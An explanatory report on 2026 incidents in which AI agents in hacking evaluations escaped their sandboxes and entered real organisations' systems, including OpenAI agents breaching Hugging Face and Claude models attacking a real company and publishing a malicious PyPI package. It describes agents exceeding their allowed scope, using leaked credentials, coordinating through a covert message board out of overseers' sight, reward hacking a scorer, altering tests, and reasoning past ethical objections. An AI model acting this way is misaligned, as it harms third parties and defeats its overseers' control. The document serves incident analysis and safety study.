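# Unauthorised access by AI models to real organisations' systems: the reported incidents and how to classify them

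## What counts as unauthorised access by an AI model

Unauthorised access by an AI model occurs when a program steered by an AI model enters a computer system, account or data store without permission from the organisation that owns the system. The definition applies whatever the people running the program intended. Two American AI developers reported such incidents in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported unauthorised access to the systems of three more organisations.

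OpenAI and Anthropic explained their cases differently. OpenAI called its models' conduct misaligned, meaning that the models' own choices went against what the developer intended. Anthropic attributed its case mainly to a test environment that had an internet connection nobody knew about. To compare these explanations, a reader needs some defined terms and needs to know whose permission is in question.

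### Agents and the tests they run in

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use, such as a web browser, a command line or an account with an online service, and acts on the results. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, gives it the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the output so that it can choose the next command. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task, usually approves the task and not each command. A run of mostly permitted steps can therefore include one that nobody allowed, and the agent can reach a system that nobody had in mind at the start. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that a report on an agent therefore has to describe its whole trajectory, whereas a single input and output might be enough for a simpler AI system.

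An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A common evaluation of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the "flag". Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that the flag is on another machine in the network, but does not prescribe a method. Anthropic began this testing in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges and has since added other benchmarks.

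The exercise should stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that keeps the agent away from real systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that execute the model's actions, with internet access switched off for some tasks. The practice targets inside are designed to look real because testers want to know how a model would perform against real ones. Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking machine therefore doesn't give the model clear evidence that it has left the exercise.

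Developers also run these tests with product safeguards switched off or turned down. Anthropic's public models come with monitoring and with classifiers, which filter out misuse. If the classifiers stopped every attempted break-in, the score would reflect them instead of the model's abilities. Anthropic aims to "measure what the underlying model can do", and OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a released model needs.

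Some test models keep more safeguards than others. Anthropic's three models ran without the filters and the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. In its first disclosure, OpenAI described models with "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. In both cases, the sandbox has to make up for the missing safeguards. Anthropic accepts that removing safeguards is safe only with proper containment, and reports that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did.

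### Three permissions

An agent that enters a system can have one of three permissions without having the others. The first comes from the system owner, the organisation whose computers the agent enters, and the second comes from the operator. The third comes from the wording of the task, which sets its scope, meaning the systems and actions that the task allows.

In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker asks its AI agent to collect a timber supplier's current prices. The supplier's public website doesn't list them. While searching, the agent finds a credential (a password, key or token that a computer accepts as proof of the right to enter). It is a password that one of the supplier's employees posted on a public forum by mistake, and it still works. The agent uses it to log in to the supplier's trade database and copies the price list.

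The access is unauthorised because the supplier never agreed to it. A working password only makes the login possible, and an employee's mistake does not amount to the company's consent. Nothing about the furniture maker can change that. Whether the furniture maker wanted the agent to log in is less clear, since it wanted prices and probably nobody there had thought about passwords. The written task, "collect the current prices", neither allows nor forbids a login. An agent that treats the lack of a prohibition as permission stays within the wording of the task but still enters a system it has no right to enter.

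Small changes to the story move the three permissions separately.

| Change to the example | System owner agrees? | Operator agrees? | Task as written | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Never considered it | Leaves it open | Unauthorised access; the operator's wishes are unclear |
| The manager tells the agent to use any login it finds | No | Yes | Allows it | Unauthorised access at a person's direction |
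| The task limits the agent to public pages | No | No | Forbids it | Unauthorised access against instructions |
| The manager takes the database for a practice copy | No | Yes, for a copy | Allows it | Unauthorised access through a mistake of fact |
| The supplier issued the login, but the task forbids its use | Yes | No | Forbids it | Breach of instructions; no unauthorised access |

The practice-copy version is close to what Anthropic reported. Its prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic now thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

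During the Hugging Face intrusion, one OpenAI agent's written reasoning about a leaked credential described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". The text distinguishes whether the task permitted the attack from whether the owner did.

Courts are still working out whose permission makes access lawful. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf, for entering Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found Amazon likely to win because Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News). The law firm Cooley concluded in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), its note on the ruling, that an agent may break the law by continuing to enter accounts on a site that prohibits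 it, even with the user's consent.

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that the appeals court reversed that ruling, holding that the main federal anti-hacking statute concerns access by a person and that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". On this reasoning, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. The court relied in part on how the product routed screen information through the user's own device. That reasoning seems hard to apply to an agent that is running on a developer's machines and not acting for a customer, as in an evaluation.

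Unauthorised access need not be a crime. A person commits the main offence under the United Kingdom's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* only if they intend to secure access, the access is unauthorised, and they know at the time that it is unauthorised. An operator who sincerely believed its sandbox was sealed would seem to lack that knowledge, but the access to someone else's system would still be unauthorised.

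### Incident, hazard and near miss

Much of the work on recording AI failures starts from definitions by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm must be of at least one of these kinds:

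- injury or other damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, counts as a hazard under this scheme.

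The scheme sorts events by their consequences. It does not directly consider permission, and its list of harms does not include unauthorised access. If an agent enters a company's database and leaves without changing anything, the event may be only a hazard. It becomes an incident if the company is harmed as a result. The threshold is fairly low, since Perset and Aranda count financial and reputational damage to an organisation as harm to property, which would seem to include the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies how far a risk has turned into actual harm as one of seven design choices for any reporting system, so two catalogues may reasonably set different thresholds.

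"Deployed" here covers models running in tests, in a developer's internal use and in products. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known catalogues, as covering harms and near harms from the deployment of AI systems. Read strictly, that description would exclude most of the reported cases of unauthorised access, because most of them come from tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was true of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, and both involved research models that the public could not use. The OECD definitions are compatible with the broader meaning, since Perset and Aranda allow that an AI system can cause harm while its makers are still developing it.

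### What part the AI played

An AI model can have any of four roles in a break-in, so its involvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself broke in.

- The agent acted. It took the step that opened the system, and no person chose that step. The Hugging Face intrusion belongs here.
- The AI was the target. Somebody gained entry to the model, or manipulated it.
- A person acted on the AI's output, for instance by running code that a chatbot had suggested without checking it.
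- A person directed the AI in an attack, choosing the victim and leaving some or all of the work to the agent.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses categories close to the first three. Perset, Aranda and Rispal list intentional misuse among the ways an AI system can be connected with an incident, and warn that one event may involve several such connections. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example in which security testers hid instructions in an email and got Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, to reveal a user's private information. Copilot was both the target of the trick and the system that revealed the information.

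The distinction affects who counts as the victim. Conventional security reporting, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, assumes that a malicious outsider attacks a system and that the system's operator suffers the damage. When an AI agent enters someone else's computers, the agent's operator is on the intruding side and may have had no malice. A form that asks about the attacker's identity and motive is poorly suited to recording such a case.

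Two cases fall just outside the subject. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to a limited number of companies. In that case the model was the target of the unauthorised access. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database during a freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025), but the user had given the agent the access it used.

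The Replit case resembles the last row of the table because the agent broke its instructions without entering anyone's system uninvited. It still meets the OECD definition of an incident if the data loss was real, but accounts of the loss differ. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists permanent data loss, whereas Fortune reported that the user, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data by hand.

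## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Hundreds of agents in the test got past the limits of their sandboxes, exchanged messages and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI had given them a benchmark to solve, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI (2026) first described its role in a statement on 21 July, updated the statement twice that month, and published a technical report on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It worked on the case with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

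### Blocked tasks and the first messages

OpenAI gave many of its agents no direct internet access during tests and training. They could still install software through a package server, a program OpenAI hosted to fetch software from outside for them. Many agents shared this server and a single credential for it, so one agent could see what another had left there. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file to the server on 20 April.

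The messages began when agents were given tasks they couldn't finish. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and left a file there as a by-product. On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it also couldn't access. It left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. OpenAI says it had not meant to set an impossible task.

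By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package server, partly by using information from the board. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed some instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. In its August summary, OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to early signals like these.

Some agents had used other people's accounts before the July intrusion. On 13 May an agent with permitted web access searched Hugging Face for its missing file, using a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed online. On 26 May other agents found six more exposed credentials, used them to create a repository (a store of files) on Hugging Face, and set up a small program there to relay web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the July intrusion. Assuming that the account holders and Hugging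 Face had not agreed to this use, both incidents were cases of unauthorised access, and the first happened about two months before the July intrusion.

### Two alerts and a restart

On 26 June, agents working on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

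The agents kept using the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI's responders investigated on 5 July and found an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's developer. A rebuilt server, without the old messages, came online on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

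OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The responders to the June alert had identified the board a week earlier, but that information apparently didn't reach the people who decided to restart.

After the fixes, agents that were supposed to work alone still shared one server, and that server could still reach the internet. Early on 8 July, agents again contacted an outside website, and later that day they had a new message board.

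OpenAI has since changed its rule for severe alerts. It now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a flag. The instructions in this test told agents that they would fail if they used any approach other than exploiting the specified weakness.

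According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within four hours, the agents had a way to work out the correct flag for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the joint findings. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. So instead of simply submitting the flags, they spent much of their later work trying to get the scorer to accept flags obtained by cheating.

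In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and received full marks. OpenAI acknowledges that the further effort, including the intrusion, brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

Agents targeted Hugging Face because it hosts datasets for testing AI models. They reasoned that it might hold records of earlier test runs, solutions to their tasks or clues about the scorer. OpenAI classes this conduct as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way that bypasses the intended task. The agents already had the answers when they broke into Hugging Face, which was not running the test.

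### Entry into Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July the same agent obtained internal data, including more credentials, from one of the servers that run Hugging Face's public service. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in.

That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a production server for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. METR could not establish why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. The remaining agents carried on until 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out.

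OpenAI gives the extent of the compromise as follows:

- Agents ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face.
- They gained full control of at least one underlying machine.
- They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging platform, among other services.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but nobody merged the change into the product. They took users' private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. They put some private data in public datasets on the platform for other agents to collect.

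*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, puts the activity at about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) gives Hugging Face's early count as more than 17,000 recorded events. Both figures count individual steps recovered from records. They indicate the scale of the operation and the speed of the agents, but not how much the agents achieved, because failed attempts are counted too.

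In its update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They only read from the other two. OpenAI had also found that its models had entered "a few accounts" in other evaluations, but it gave no exact number.

The technical report describes two of the outside parties in more detail. One was a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents used this person's account for storage from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI found no sign that they had affected the rest of the service. The other was a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Agents broke into an application that this customer was running for CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal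 confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. A single test therefore led to unauthorised access at several organisations and in several people's accounts, and a catalogue could record it as one incident or as half a dozen.

### How the two companies connected the events

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know which model the system used. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

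Meanwhile, the agents had gone back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI investigated after an alert on 19 July and began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of them after its breach. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests.

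Hugging Face therefore discovered and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI uses automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning (the chain of thought), but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may be right, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitors better at spotting this type of behaviour, so the estimate doesn't measure how well they would spot a new type.

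### What OpenAI found in the models' training

The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI also sells to the public, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the participating agents to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and testing. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training sometimes rewarded these attempts. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the environment where the original was stored, copied the library and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no setting for that.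 The agent gave itself control of the machine, changed the time directly and also received a reward.

Unauthorised messages between agents developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training also led agents without the tool to look for other ways to communicate. Over the same kind of training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

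The test conditions also affected the agents' behaviour. Agents that had more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Even that reduction leaves some attempts when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did here.

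### The METR and Redwood investigation

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so only a small share used the board. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for some hours beforehand, over 90% joined it quickly.

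The agents divided up the work. One with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of these on. Agents developed conventions for asking each other to wait and for vetoing plans. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of finishing their task, because the results would help the rest. METR thinks the group reached some results that no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

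#### What the agents' reasoning showed

In the transcripts, agents repeatedly wrote that the attack was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote, meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope but carried on, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

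For this question, METR ran its checks on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. These are enough to show that some agents recognised the boundary and crossed it, but they are weak evidence of how many of the 700 did. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect everything that determines its actions, although reasoning this explicit is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding of the task.

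Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. Another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped the plan. A third refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

OpenAI describes an agent that wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Neither agent had authority over the other or over Hugging Face.

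METR also searched all its transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human. It found between three and six, but none of them did. Reasons they gave included that reporting was not their task and that they saw no available way to report.

#### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover how the behaviour arose in May or the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. It also did not examine whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, how far the security breach went, or how well OpenAI responded.

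The investigators relied on data supplied by OpenAI and could not search its systems directly. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided much larger datasets on the third visit. METR estimates that it eventually received a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident, so METR could not run it to test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances.

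The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR reports that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. It did not catch them lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had. The counts of messages and participants seem fairly reliable, since the investigators could trace messages to particular transcripts, but judgements about motive seem less reliable.

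METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it says so.

### Where the accounts differ

METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not try to confirm it. OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings. The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events, which is reassuring, but they are based on much of the same data.

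OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ most clearly on motive, though in both the agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI presents the intrusion mainly as an attempt to find or steal answers. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In its classification of 100 agents' reasons for joining, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for 30%. METR says the distinction between the two motives is often ambiguous, and it did not check the classifications in detail. But OpenAI also reports that the agents already had a way to produce the right flags, which fits METR's reading better.

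A smaller difference is in the number of credentials found on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14 that could make changes on Hugging Face, whereas METR writes that the agent found two working ones. Neither organisation explains the gap. The accounts also differ on whether agents falsified records of their own actions. METR found small test alterations in about 7% of its transcripts, while OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

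The two accounts also give different impressions of how much the agents resisted. OpenAI quotes several that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." METR also mentions refusals, but it puts participation at over 90% and concludes that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

Some early statements did not last. The changes matter because news reports and incident catalogues often rely on the first version.

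| Early statement | Later account |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July: an autonomous agent system broke in, model unknown | OpenAI, 21 July: its own models did it |
| OpenAI, 21 July: a "pre-release model" took part | OpenAI, 28 July: the model was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release |
| OpenAI, 21 July: the models broke in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's production database | OpenAI, August: the models attempted to steal solutions. METR, August: they mainly wanted information about the scorer |
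| OpenAI, 21 July: its security team discovered the activity internally | OpenAI, August: staff had seen related signs in late May and on 27 June, and the decisive alert came after Hugging Face's disclosure |

The last of these early statements was accurate but incomplete. A reader in July would have concluded from it that OpenAI's controls had caught the problem, but by August it was clear that the controls had missed it several times.

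### The September pause

OpenAI had another containment failure two months later. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task in a training run was supposed to see only an offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet.

OpenAI stopped that training run. Some days later it also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had checked the repair and tested the system further. It admitted that its safety case, the argument that it could run the model safely, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped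 containment* (2026), the "kill switch" failed.

The reports name no outside system that the agent entered without permission. Anyone can use a public chatbot, and the reports don't suggest that the agent used another person's account or got into private data. On this evidence, the agent broke its operator's restrictions, which was a containment failure without unauthorised access. It belongs in the record as a near miss because agents that reached the internet in July had gone on to break into other organisations' systems.

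The pause is easy to confuse with a different set of events. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. If they used keys issued to someone else, that would still be unauthorised access. In another case, agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The regulator said that "no nonpublic information was accessed".

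Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

When OpenAI announced the pause, it said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It also said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops and other problems emerge.

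## Intrusions from tests left connected to the internet

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to reach the internet from their sandboxes. In another group of cases, the test machines were already online. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems from such machines. Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, ran the test environment in every case.

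### How the tests were set up

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, and Anthropic wrongly described the machines as offline in its prompt. According to Anthropic, neither company knew until late July that the machines were connected to the internet.

The public explanations of the error are not fully consistent. Anthropic called it both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. A misconfiguration would mean that both companies wanted the machine kept off the internet and someone set it up wrongly, whereas a misunderstanding could mean that one of them expected it to be connected. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically did have internet access.

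Irregular maintains that it gave the models access "unintentionally". CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company also argues that a full test of a model's hacking ability requires the internet. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the isolation controls were not configured for these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). That omission could have been accidental or deliberate.

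Internet access was only part of why the models went after real companies. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model looked beyond its intended target after that target had stopped responding or had not yielded the flag. OpenAI's agents had also started looking for other routes when they couldn't finish a task.

### Anthropic's review

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

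The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six led to unauthorised access. In four of them, Claude attacked the same company, and Anthropic counts these four as one incident.

That count was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic had used to search the records missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling records for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. The company disclosed it on 9 September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

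By then Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then examined more closely. The search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, and no others "of similar or worse severity". But that wording does not rule out less serious incidents, and Claude was reviewing models from its own family.

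In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures, but in September it called the models' behaviour misaligned. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

In the first incident, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company, found the real company's web application and attacked that instead. The other three runs were largely similar.

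In July Anthropic reported that the model had extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live business data. It called this the most serious impact it had found. In September it added that, in the run it studied most closely, the model had downloaded all the users' email addresses, collected their chat histories and deleted a user account. The deletion matters because the July account described only a loss of confidentiality. The attack ended when the company's system stopped responding.

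Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

To find out why the model continued, Anthropic cut the recorded run at various points and inserted questions. The model answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not have permission. It seems to have assumed it was allowed in because it could reach the site and recognised the name.

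Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with small changes to what the model had just read. With no changes, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the site belonged to an established business made almost no difference. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced the figure to about 23%, and nearly all the remaining activity was reading. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the model left the site alone every time.

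So Opus 4.7 responded much more to information about permission than to information about whether the company was real. This supports Anthropic's view that stating the scope would have helped, at least for this model. However, the replays are limited evidence because they start partway through an attack, so the model may be continuing what it was already doing, and because another model judges most of the results.

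### Mythos 5 and the harmful package

Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900. It decided to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, and expected the fictional company's computers to install it. Anthropic thinks the exercise's designers may have intended something like this inside the simulation, but Mythos 5 used the real registry.

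The model spent most of the run trying to open an account on the registry. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried unsuccessfully to get money for one. Eventually it found a free email service that the registry accepted. Anthropic said in July that a human participant would probably have realised by this point that it was no longer just a test.

The package was online for less than an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to Mythos 5, which used them to enter that company's live database. The model had not chosen the company as a target and had no prior information that it existed. The run timed out while the model was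 preparing another package.

Early on, Mythos 5 had considered that the internet might be real. It wrote that publishing the package would then be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as a sign that the environment was staged. When the scanners began to install its package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

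In July Anthropic accepted the model's stated belief more or less at face value. Its later experiments make that harder to do:

- Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled what it saw as real in only about 1% of its actions.
- At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to go ahead.
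- A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.
- A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action. If it came three turns earlier, it worked only 40% of the time.

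The second result is the most informative, because weakening the model's belief in the simulation should have reduced the attacks if a sincere belief had been driving them. The last result suggests that the model's own recent actions strongly influenced what it did next. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the first and third incidents.

Anthropic also looked in the model's internal activity for signs that the model doubted what it was writing. It found some, but the tools can produce false readings, and the company treats this evidence as weak. Anthropic considers this incident the most worrying of the four and has published the transcript.

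### The research model that stopped

The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. The model's practice target was set to run for only 24 hours, and the test environment shut the target down while the model was still working. The model reached the internet while looking for the missing target.

Unlike Mythos 5, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that machines close to its own lost target belonged to other players in the exercise. It broke into one company's system with basic, well-known techniques, downloaded files and installed a program to control the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In September, Anthropic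 wrote that the model had got into several neighbouring systems, then corrected this to one the next day.

In July Anthropic found this case somewhat encouraging, because the newest of the three models was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. It later replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, for up to ten more actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic acknowledges that the original result may have been lucky. Even a small chance of stopping at each step could add up over a long run, but only if the model's decisions are fairly independent, and Anthropic doesn't know whether they are.

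A change to the instructions had a much larger effect. Anthropic told the model that it could use a command to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays with this instruction, starting from the point where the target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time.

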